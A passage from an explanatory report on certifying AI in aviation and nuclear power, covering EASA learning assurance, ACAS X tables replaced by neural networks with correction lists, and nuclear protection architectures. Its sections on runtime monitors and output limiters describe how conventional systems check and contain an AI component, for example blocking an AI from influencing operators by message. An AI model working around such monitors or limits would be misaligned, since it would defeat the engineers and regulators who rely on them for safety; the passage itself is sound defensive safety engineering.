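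The same few lines run for every input. Their main decision is whether a total is negative. A single run will normally produce both outcomes, because some of the 300 totals are negative and others positive. One test can therefore reach even the coverage that level A requires, while leaving untested 53,791 of the 53,792 situations the network has to handle.

Traceability fails for a related reason. An engineer can trace the multiply-and-add code to a requirement, but that code is the same in a good network and a dangerous one. The networks differ in the values of their 21,105 parameters, and an engineer cannot trace any individual value to a requirement. Zietsman quotes an EASA research report that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

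Zietsman also blames random outputs. These are a problem for language models, but a frozen network like this one always gives the same output for the same input. Compliance with DO-178C still cannot establish whether that output is correct.

### Learning assurance

In EASA's substitute, learning assurance, much of the evidence comes from the data and the training instead of the code. Developers must also show that the model stays reliable when conditions vary.

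Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA's process adds steps for the learned model, which turn the V into a W:

1. Write requirements for the learned component and define the conditions in which it must work.
2. Collect and label the data, and check that they cover those conditions.
3. Train the model and verify it.
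4. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.
5. Check the data and the learning process independently, then test the whole component against its requirements.

Developers need to verify the model before and after conversion because conversion can change it. For example, they may round its parameters to save memory, and the rounded network can give a different answer when two options have nearly equal scores.

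The component's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it must work. For the collision network, these include distances of up to 56,000 feet to the other aircraft, at any bearing. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot show which requirement produced an output, but they can show that they trained and tested the model for the conditions in which it produced that output.

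This works only if the tests leave no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the domain into many small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Three inputs with ten intervals each give 1,000 boxes, but ten inputs give 10 billion, most of which would contain no data. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so developers have to describe its domain in broader terms such as weather, time of day and type of runway. Two images that match on all of these can still be very different inputs to a network.

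EASA adjusts the evidence it expects according to a component's assurance level and how much authority people give the AI. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels.

| AI level | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No link to a decision |
| 1 | Improves what a person perceives, or suggests what to do | The person, who also carries out the action |
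| 2 | Selects and carries out some actions | The person or the AI, with the person able to override it at any time |
| 3 | Decides and acts with little or no human involvement | The AI |

Software at a low AI level can still be risky. Software that only displays a runway's position is level 1, but if it shows the wrong position, a pilot could land in the wrong place.

### How critical a learned component may be

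In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in items below assurance levels A and B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C requires any evidence. EASA explains that it has little operational experience with its guidance and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet.

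In conventional systems, designers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for two independent parts that back each other up. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside a machine-learning component, so a manufacturer could not get around the ceilings by installing two networks side by side and treating each as less critical.

The ceiling for supervised learning is close to the highest assurance level developers have demonstrated. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fits machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for a few applications, including runway sign recognition.

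EASA already applies concept papers to individual projects, although they are not law. It does so through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has drafted a special condition for machine learning because its specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover it. EASA's AI programme manager expected that an AI system for detecting air traffic could be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

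EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone-training company 120magl, lists several exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that list is complete, the proposal would be somewhat more permissive than the 2024 paper, which kept supervised learning out of level B as well.

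The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to AI level 3, to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to symbolic AI. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, and it differs from a conventional program because its reasoning engine works out conclusions that nobody wrote down individually.

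The draft would also relax the ban on lower assurance levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that an application that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for a one-level reduction. EASA would never allow this for catastrophic failures, and a dedicated board would judge each case. The idea is reasonable, because refusing a helpful system also leads to deaths. But the manufacturer would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had flown in ordinary service. EASA's draft suggests "shadow operations", in which the AI runs on real data without affecting the flight.

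Approval of the higher AI levels may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve level 2 systems, or level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035. He gives 2050 for systems that nobody can override.

### Learning in service

The 2024 concept paper covers only models frozen by the time of approval. It does not forbid systems that keep learning in service, but an applicant would have no agreed way to certify one.

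EASA told Halldale that, under the proposed rules, continuous or online learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments". 120magl also lists online learning among the proposal's exclusions. Developers may retrain a model away from the aircraft and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

When EASA announced the June 2026 draft, it did not list learning in service among the additions. Guidance on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, widens the choice of training methods but does not necessarily allow training to continue in flight. The software can do all its training in a simulator, after which the developers freeze the model and submit it for approval.

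The FAA's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes locked models from adaptive ones, calling them *learned* and *learning* AI. The FAA can treat each new version of a learned model as a change to an approved design, but the assurance work for learning AI would have to continue for as long as the system operates.

European and US authorities both expect support from a joint industry standard, which the engineering society SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes it as a W-shaped process that reuses much of DO-178C and its hardware equivalent, and that regulators are expected to accept as a way of complying with the new rules. Under the standard, developers would trace a model to its data rather than code to requirements, and would demonstrate statistical limits on the model's performance.

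The standard has been in development for years. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) refers to a version that was open for consultation in 2025, and in June 2026 Zietsman gave a target completion date of December 2026. Until the standard is finished, manufacturers have to agree on much of the evidence with the regulator for each project.

### ACAS X: logic that a computer optimised

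Collision avoidance systems are the last defence when two aircraft come too close. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS II, the present generation, by hand. It often raises false alerts, which add to pilots' workload. In the ACAS X family, ACAS Xa is meant to replace TCAS II on existing aircraft, and ACAS Xu adds left and right turns for unmanned aircraft.

The developers of ACAS X instead described the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of choices whose results are partly random. Each state records facts such as the difference in altitude, how fast both aircraft are climbing, the time left until they are closest and the last instruction given. The model also includes the probability of each next state and a penalty for every bad outcome. A computer then calculates a value for each instruction a in each state s:

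Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, which is negative for an alert or a near-collision. P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the last term is the value of the best instruction available there. The sum runs over all possible next states. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft are closest, when the outcome is known, and works backwards in time.

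A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the penalties determine the advice. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and 20 for an alert. If doing nothing leaves a 0.5% risk of a near-collision and climbing reduces it to 0.05%, the expected penalty is 50 points for doing nothing and 20 + 5 = 25 for climbing, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the risks are 0.2% and 0.02%, the expected penalties are 20 and 22, so the system issues no alert. Raising the penalty for alerts would reduce false alarms but would also delay some alerts.

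The computer does all of this before release and stores the values in a table. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the encounter about once a second, looks up each instruction's value and selects the instruction with the highest value, without learning from the encounter.

Other people can also examine a fixed table. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proved mathematically which instructions are safe in which positions, under stated assumptions about how aircraft move. They compared a development version of ACAS X with their theorem and found cases where its advice conflicted with it. Such conflicts are much easier to find before release when the logic does not change.

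ACAS X is good evidence for keeping decision logic fixed in service. Whether it also keeps AI out of the decision depends on what counts as AI. The FAA has described the development of ACAS X as machine learning, but the optimiser calculates the best response under a model that people wrote, so the table contains no trained network. However, nobody wrote the individual entries, and an engineer who wants to know why one of them is "climb" must examine the probabilities and penalties used to compute the whole table.

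### Replacing the table with neural networks

The optimisation produces tables that take up hundreds of gigabytes before they are reduced, according to Christensen and colleagues. The table for ACAS Xu's horizontal advice still exceeds 2 gigabytes after developers thinned it out about 180-fold, while recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in much less space.

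A network that reproduces nearly all of a table may still output an instruction to turn towards another aircraft. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about a network, and used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property was that a network should never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The time such proofs take grows exponentially with the size of the network, and ten properties do not cover everything in the table.

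Christensen's group used a more direct method called a Safety Net. After training a network, they ran it on every entry in the table and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The system checks this list of corrections first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed. A poor network makes the list longer but does not make the system less accurate. The group tested the method on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified public versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

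| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks reproduce correctly | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The group trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is appropriate here because the table contains every situation the system can look up, so the network never encounters an unseen case. Testing on the training data would be a serious fault in a medical model. The developers can also repeat the complete check automatically for each new network.

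The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. Real aircraft are usually between those points, so the system uses the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. At a distance of 40,000 feet, the other aircraft could be up to about 3,100 feet to one side of where the system assumes it is. The original systems instead blend the values of neighbouring points.

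An earlier version of the method had a stronger guarantee. In 2021, Damour and colleagues divided part of the ACAS Xu problem into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's answers for that box. This approach covers the space between points, but only for fixed speeds of both aircraft and one value of the time to closest approach. Their networks also took up 122 to 218 megabytes.

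At the scale of the 2026 experiment, the networks aren't needed. A system that looks up only the best instruction at the nearest point could store it in one byte per entry, which would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the plain table could also be packed more tightly. Networks might save space in the full ACAS X systems, whose tables are up to 10,000 times larger, but these simplified versions don't show how long the corrections would be.

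The experiment is more valuable as a demonstration of assurance. It puts a learned model inside the decision logic and still establishes what the system will do at every point in the table. This is possible because the table provides a complete set of correct answers to check the model against. Developers of a network that looks for runways in camera images have no such table.

A perfect copy also reproduces any mistakes in the original. If the optimisation assumed that pilots respond within five seconds but they take eight, the Safety Net will give the same wrong advice as the original, much as the software on the 737 MAX implemented a flawed requirement.

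### Runtime monitors

When developers cannot check every case beforehand, they can add a *runtime monitor*, a simpler component that checks the AI's behavior during flight and switches to a backup if it detects a possible problem. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes how to build one. The monitor is aviation's version of the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend around weakly assured components.

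In 2020, Cofer and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a neural network that used camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line while taxiing. Several monitors checked the network's behaviour, and the system could intervene when they detected a problem. It remained safe even when the network was faulty.

A monitor can compare inputs with the operational design domain, compare outputs with those of an independent sensor, or check that the aircraft stays within physical limits. Comparing inputs with the domain is the weakest of these checks, because a network can be wrong about an image that falls within the domain. An independent sensor would catch such an error unless the same fog or glare affects it too.

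The backup matters as much as the monitor. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a pilot on approach can usually climb away and try again. During a near-collision there may be no safe default, because taking no action could also lead to a collision. This is a good reason to prefer complete checking in advance for collision avoidance, while a monitor may be enough for taxiing.

According to a literature review cited by Christensen's group, no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Formal proof, runtime monitoring and design restrictions each satisfy only some of the certification objectives.

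EASA's proposed rules would also require organisations to track an AI system's performance over months of service. That could reveal a gradual decline, but it would not stop a wrong action during a particular flight.

### AI as a development tool

AI can also help build aircraft software that contains no AI. A developer might ask a language model to write code from a requirement, suggest tests or look for mistakes. The software on the aircraft would stay fixed until people changed it.

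Developers sometimes have to *qualify* a tool, which means gathering evidence that it works reliably. The rules are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. Whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether anyone would notice its mistakes, and EASA applies the same principle to AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such checks, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

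This exemption matters because a language model would be very hard to qualify. It has the same traceability problem as any neural network, and suppliers replace their models often. Zietsman explains that developers must requalify a qualified tool when it changes, although analyzing the change can limit how much work they must repeat.

The verification has to be independent as well as complete. If a language model misreads the cabin altitude limit as 10,000 metres and writes both the code and the tests, the tests will pass. A person writing tests directly from the requirement would find the mistake immediately. Reading the code might not be enough, given how often clinicians accept plausible errors from software.

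The usual checks help least when AI drafts the requirements, because developers can check code against a requirement but can check a top-level requirement only against their understanding of the aircraft and its crew. Mistakes in requirements account for the software-related accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, so using AI to draft requirements may be riskier than using it to write code.

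Using AI tools for verification is a separate difficulty. 120magl lists AI verification tools without independent human checks among the exclusions from EASA's proposed rules. Machine-checked proofs could help, because developers would have to qualify the small proof checker but not the AI that wrote the proof.

### The pilots' objection

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from December 2025, the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) call "black box" systems unsuitable for the cockpit if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions. The associations want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system. They also argue that AI should offer pilots options, never a fixed outcome, and explain how it selected them and how confident it is.

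The demand for options would not suit every system. Collision avoidance systems give a single instruction, and international rules require pilots to follow it unless that would endanger the aircraft. Pilots would not have time to choose from a list of alternatives. ECA and IFALPA may not intend to rule these systems out, because they also write that AI should have no more authority than a normal aircraft system.

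Their concern about opacity is harder to dismiss. Pilots cannot inspect a conventional autopilot's code during a flight either, but they can rely on engineers having traced and tested each line. Nobody has done this for a neural network. An explanation on the cockpit display does not make up for that if, like some explanation methods tested in medicine, it does not reliably reflect how the model reached its answer.

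EASA has not answered the associations point by point. In the Halldale article, where ECA repeats its objection, EASA emphasises that crews must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene. It also points to the initial limits on criticality and the exclusion of continuous learning. In its 2024 paper, EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

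The two sides therefore disagree about whether safeguards around a component can replace understanding what happens inside it. For collision tables, a complete check makes the network's opacity largely harmless, because engineers know its output at every point before take-off. For a network that interprets camera images, safety depends much more on the safeguards. EASA's ceilings make this disagreement less consequential for now, because they keep supervised learning out of items whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

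## Nuclear power: simplicity, independence and limits on AI outputs

EASA asks developers for evidence about the learned component itself. Nuclear regulators expect to rely more on the equipment around it, because nuclear engineers have long designed plants assuming that any single part can fail.

### How four channels vote

A typical reactor protection system has four sets of instruments, called channels, for each quantity it measures, such as coolant pressure. Each channel has its own sensor and power supply and compares its reading with the set limit. The system trips the reactor, or shuts it down, if at least two of the four readings pass the limit. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and a trip cuts their current so that the rods fall in. A power failure therefore also shuts the reactor down.

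Requiring more votes to shut down the reactor makes a needless shutdown less likely but a missed emergency more likely. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and, during normal operation, a 1% chance of showing a false alarm at any given moment. The table assumes the channels fail independently.

| Votes needed to trip | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false trip |
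|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

With two votes needed, the system misses an emergency only if at least three of the four channels fail. If each channel fails with probability p, the chance of this is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 1 in 250,000 here. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing while the reactor runs. Two votes from the other three still trip the reactor, and the chance of a missed emergency rises to about 1 in 3,400, still far lower than with a single channel.

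### How a shared fault defeats the vote

Suppose instead that one in twenty channel failures has a cause that disables all four channels at once, such as a technician setting every limit too high. The chance of a missed emergency is then at least 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. That is more than a hundred times the chance with independent channels, and adding more channels of the same kind would barely reduce it.

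Software faults often affect all four channels at once. If the channels run the same program on nearly the same readings, a mistake in the program produces four wrong votes. Four copies of one neural network would likewise give no protection against an error the network learned in training.

The main defence against shared faults is diversity, which means doing the same job by different methods. The UK's Sizewell B plant has a computer-based protection system and a separate one built from magnetic logic, which runs no software. If a backup fails once in 1,000 demands and shares no weaknesses with the main system, both would fail together about once in 2 million demands.

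Engineers cannot assume that separately developed systems will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two neural networks with different designs could also fail on the same cases if they learned from the same data.

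Separating safety systems from each other protects against physical causes of simultaneous failure. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled several safety systems at once because their cables ran close together.

Defence in depth applies the same thinking to the whole plant. The control system keeps conditions steady, the protection system trips the reactor if control fails, emergency cooling removes the remaining heat, and a containment building holds in radioactive material if these are not enough. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect these principles, along with simplicity, to remain valid for AI. Simplicity helps because engineers can list and analyse the ways simple equipment fails.

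A conventional protection system has no AI in its decision logic, and that logic does not change itself in service. The three regulators do not require either property for the plant as a whole.

### Four regions of risk

The joint paper sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts.

| Region | Effect of an AI failure | Role of the AI | What the regulators emphasise |
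|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none on safety | Assists people | More freedom to deploy |
| 2 | Little or none on safety | Acts with little or no human involvement | Upkeep of the model; less time for people to step in |
| 3 | Could be serious | Assists people | Thorough checks of each output before use |
| 4 | Could be serious | Acts with little or no human involvement | The AI must work, or sturdier systems must contain its failures |

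An AI tool that helps design or maintain a safety system would fall in region 3. People have time to check its output, but an error they miss could stay hidden for years, and could affect several plants if they all use the same tool. Region 4 includes AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, so the regulators do contemplate a learned model inside the decision logic. They add that some failures would be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

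The boundary between the upper and lower regions is easy to misjudge. In the paper's example, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends doing some maintenance less often. The turbine is not a safety system, and the AI has no connection to the reactor. But with less maintenance, the turbine may have more unexpected shutdowns, each of which can cause a reactor trip.

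Suppose the protection system fails once in 2,000 demands and turbine faults cause one demand every two years. The system would then fail to respond about once in 4,000 years. If the AI's advice triples the number of turbine faults, the system would fail to respond about once in 1,300 years, even though the system itself is unchanged. Feedback to the AI about its mistake would also be slow, because there would still be only three faults every two years.

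### A failure probability that nobody can supply

A nuclear safety case normally includes an estimate of how often each important component fails. The joint paper concludes that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. It suggests that integrity, the confidence that a safety function will work when needed, may have to come from the architecture around the AI.

Later work has not changed this. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by the UK regulator, the safety consultancy Adelard judges that building enough confidence in the AI component itself is "very unlikely to be feasible", and that any justification would mainly concern the wider system. *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's account of an exercise with regulators, operators and developers,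 lists standards for verifying AI among the guidance that still needs to be written.

The regulators' conclusion needs some qualification. A frozen network that passed 46,000 simulated emergencies would have the same statistical support as conventional software for a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but only for emergencies like the simulated ones. Real emergencies are rare and varied, so nobody can be sure that a simulator includes every kind or produces them in the right proportions.

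Adelard points out that AI is more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that were rare in its training data, such as those produced when other components fail. A network trained on thousands of hours of normal operation might therefore be least reliable when a pump has broken and a sensor is giving false readings. Multiplying the network's average error rate by the pump's failure rate would understate the risk of both failing together, because the two failures are not independent.

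The UK's usual approach to justifying safety software is also harder to apply to AI. It requires evidence that the developers followed excellent practice throughout, and an independent assessment of the finished system. Good practice for AI is still unsettled. An independent assessor can prove that the code running a network will not crash, but can often do little more with the trained model than test it as a black box. Adelard adds that such tests leave gaps, because AI outputs can change abruptly between similar inputs.

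Adelard assumes a pre-trained model in most of its analysis because, in its view, it is usually infeasible to show that a model that keeps learning can change only in safe ways. This supports the case against letting a model change itself in service, but not a general rule against AI in the decision logic.

### Letting the AI choose only among safe outputs

The joint paper recommends using conventional systems to limit what an AI component receives and what it can send out. If every output the limits allow is safe, the plant can tolerate an incorrect output from the AI.

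In a hypothetical example, an AI adjusts the target water level in a steam generator, the vessel in which heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. If the level is too low, the generator removes too little heat, and if it is too high, water may reach the turbine. Engineers have shown that any target from 45% to 55% is safe. A simple circuit checks each target from the AI and keeps the previous one if the new one is outside this range, so a target of 90% would have no effect.

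The AI makes the decision here, and a fixed rule restricts it. The hospital example has the opposite arrangement, with a language model supplying the facts and a fixed rule choosing the dose. In the steam generator, the safety case can assume that the AI always sends the worst target allowed, so nobody needs to know how often it errs. For that assumption to work, the design has to meet several conditions:

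- Every permitted value is safe in every plant state in which the AI is active. A target of 45% might be acceptable at full power but not during start-up.
- Every sequence of permitted values is safe. Swinging between 45% and 55% every minute could wear out a valve, so the circuit should also limit how fast the target changes.
- The circuit does not depend on the AI, or on sensors, power supplies or networks whose failure could disable both.
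- The AI has no other way to affect the plant, such as a message that persuades an operator to open a valve.
- The plant stays safe if the AI stops sending anything.

Limits on inputs are weaker. A conventional filter can reject a temperature outside the range in the training data, but it may accept a normal temperature and a normal pressure that have never occurred together. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in the same exercise suggested tight boundaries to keep AI within the conditions it was trained on. They also suggested comparing its output with fixed rules or a physics model.

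The exercise covered the use of AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Participants stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers. Their caution makes sense, because running closer to the limits reduces the margin that would otherwise absorb the AI's mistakes.

### When no safe range exists

Limits on outputs cannot make an AI safe if the same output could prevent an accident in one situation and cause one in another. For example, the core needs a lot of extra water for emergency cooling after a leak, but without a leak, too much water can fill the system completely and make its pressure hard to control.

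At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. An instrument led the operators to believe that the system held plenty of water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. No fixed range for the water flow would have been safe both with and without the leak. A limiter would have needed information about the leak, and a simple system that could reliably detect the leak could also have kept the water flowing without any AI.

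For reactor trips, a one-sided limit can work, in which the AI can request extra trips but has no means of blocking one from the conventional system. If the AI missed an emergency, the plant would be no worse protected than before, as long as nobody had weakened the conventional system because they expected the AI to help. False alarms would still be a drawback, since every unnecessary trip places a demand on safety equipment.

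The regulators also accept that the benefit of AI can outweigh the harm from its failures. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. A robot might damage the cabinet, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid. Designers would still need to plan how to recover from a failure.

### What plants use

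The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* lists equipment monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning as classic applications of machine learning in reactor operations. Researchers have worked on AI for nuclear power for decades, but the IAEA wrote in 2025 that gaps must still be closed before the technology can move from research into operational use.

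Much of the recent AI activity concerns paperwork. The 2025 and 2026 agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include talks on a document search tool from the reactor developer TerraPower, AI support for licence renewal at Duke Energy, engineering workflows at Constellation, and a virtual assistant from EPRI, the industry's research institute. These talks show what companies are working on, but not how widely they use these tools.

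NuScale, which designs small reactors, found in a first trial that AI search tools cut information retrieval time by up to 80%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That figure measures speed, but safety also depends on engineers finding the correct version of a procedure. *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) describes using AI to convert a reactor safety document into the form that the NRC requires. Reviewers can compare the two documents before anyone relies on the new one.

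Other tools deal with equipment. At the NRC's 2025 symposium, Westinghouse presented AI for visual inspections and for choosing how to arrange fuel in a reactor core. Engineers can check a proposed fuel arrangement with conventional physics software before loading it. A technical report for the NRC describes a model trained on sensor readings from normal operation. The model alerts staff when a component's performance looks unusual, and they decide what to do.

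Such monitoring affects safety more if a plant uses it to meet its obligation to test pumps and valves regularly, because a missed fault could then stay hidden for longer, as in the turbine example. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined this use for safety-related equipment. In slides from May 2026, the NRC (2026) describes a way to decide how closely to examine a monitoring system, based on how important the component is to safety, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts its condition, what a failure would lead to, and how well proven the technology is.

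Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* states that four US reactors already use AI in live operation. Two belong to Constellation, which reportedly uses AI for predictive maintenance, fuel planning and monitoring core temperatures. The others belong to the utility PG&E and Purdue University. None of the uses the article describes is a protection function.

No regulator appears to have approved AI for a reactor protection function. The closest official statement, in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), is that AI has seen only limited deployment in operations, particularly where it supports safety-related functions. In the United States, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a project in which one national laboratory wrote a mock application for a machine-learning safety system and another developed a way to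 evaluate it. The need for a mock application suggests that regulators have had few real ones to learn from.

### Rules written for people and ordinary software

The US has no AI-specific rules for nuclear plants, but its general rules still apply. A plant must evaluate changes to its equipment and procedures, whether or not they involve AI, and must ask the NRC's permission for changes above certain thresholds. The Fierce Network article therefore exaggerates when it calls the absence of AI-specific rules a regulatory void.

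The NRC had its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides reviewed and considers them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that need clarification. (Its website now calls AI "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 led to the change, and NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term refers to the same technologies.)

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes a review that found potential gaps in 71 guides. Some guides assume that a person will perform an action, and some testing programmes may omit AI. The reviewers found that existing AI standards do not readily fill the gaps, and they recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events and fail-safe design. An NRC working group nevertheless put new regulations among its least preferred options and favoured guidance suited to each use.

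That is reasonable for document search and equipment monitoring, where the uses are still changing. It would be less satisfactory for a protection function, because the applicant and the regulator would have to work out how much evidence is enough. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

The UK sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them. ONR worked with several operators to examine two proposed uses of AI to interpret images, and found no fundamental incompatibility with existing regulation. ONR's report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. According to ONR, an earlier UK trial led to the advice that operators should assume their training data are no longer adequate when they move an AI to a new task. For example, a camera system that detects fires in an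 office building would need new evidence before operators used it in a room full of safety equipment.

### Too much trust and too little

Reactor operators learn to trust their instruments, which are reliable and easy to compare. If three pressure gauges agree and a fourth differs, the operator knows to suspect the fourth. An AI that summarises the plant's condition in a sentence does not allow this kind of comparison.

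The joint paper warns that operators may trust an AI completely because it usually works, and stop checking it, so they would no longer be an effective backup. Experiments with clinicians have shown how easily this happens. Adelard describes several causes, including good early results on easy cases and an operator's doubts about doing a complex task alone. Operators can also keep trusting a model after the plant changes and the model becomes less accurate.

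Operators may also second-guess every output, or ignore an AI that raises too many false alarms. Ignoring alarms can be sensible when most are false. If a monitor checked 1,000 components once a day and wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy ones, it would raise about 300 false alarms a month. If one component a month really failed, about one alarm in 300 would be genuine, and staff who investigated every alarm would have little time for anything else.

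The regulators suggest alarms for doubtful AI performance, displays of uncertainty, and training in recognising failures and taking over. They also recommend keeping minimum qualifications for staff whose work AI supports. Adelard adds that the display should make less trustworthy information look different from instrument readings. Otherwise an operator might give a generated summary the same weight as a pressure gauge reading.

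Taking over from an AI is itself a risk. An operator who has watched the AI run the plant for months may have only a few minutes to understand what it was doing and correct it. An AI with a lot of freedom may also reach a good result by an unusual route. Adelard notes that its first steps could look like a failure, so an operator might interrupt a sound plan.

### The case for autonomous small reactors

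Staffing costs are one reason to want more autonomy in small reactors. Suppose operating staff cost $2 million a year. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, that adds about 25 cents to each megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant and about $51 at a 5-megawatt one. A company that wants to run many small reactors in remote places has a strong incentive to do without a crew at each one.

Developers also argue that automation could be safer, because people make mistakes. In the NRC's *Fiscal Years 2023-2027 Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*, Ian Davis of the reactor developer X-energy expects AI to reduce operator-caused events by partly removing people from the loop. He asks for ways to measure the trustworthiness of both AI and operators. In Federal News Network's *Powering the future*, Rick Vilim of Argonne National Laboratory argues that an operator is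 "limited by human bandwidth" and can notice only so many things at once.

These are good arguments for reducing the operator's workload, but weaker ones for using AI to do it. Ross Moore of Oklo, another reactor developer, pointed out to the NRC that a machine can control a plant without human intervention or AI, and that the NRC already regulates such automation. The NRC agreed that automation and AI are different but kept its highest autonomy level for AI that makes decisions alone. It told Davis that it would consider trustworthiness when developing its framework.

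The physics of some small reactors strengthens the case for AI. If the reaction slows down by itself as the core heats up, and natural air flow can remove the remaining heat, a bad control decision may reduce electricity output without endangering anyone. The physics then serves the same purpose as an output limiter. A developer would have to show that this holds for every sequence of actions available to the AI, even when equipment is broken.

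The UK nuclear regulator, ONR, wants attention to shift gradually from uses of AI with low autonomy and little safety significance to more ambitious ones. Adelard recommends developing ways to assure AI that has only limited control, such as adjusting one setting within a fixed range, before attempting full autonomy.

Some US researchers are already preparing for full autonomy. According to POWER (2026), Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The demonstration could show how such a system behaves and how people supervise it, but it could not establish a low failure rate by itself. By the formula for failure-free testing, if one reactor ran for ten years without a serious failure, that would rule out only rates above about one failure every two years, at 99% confidence.
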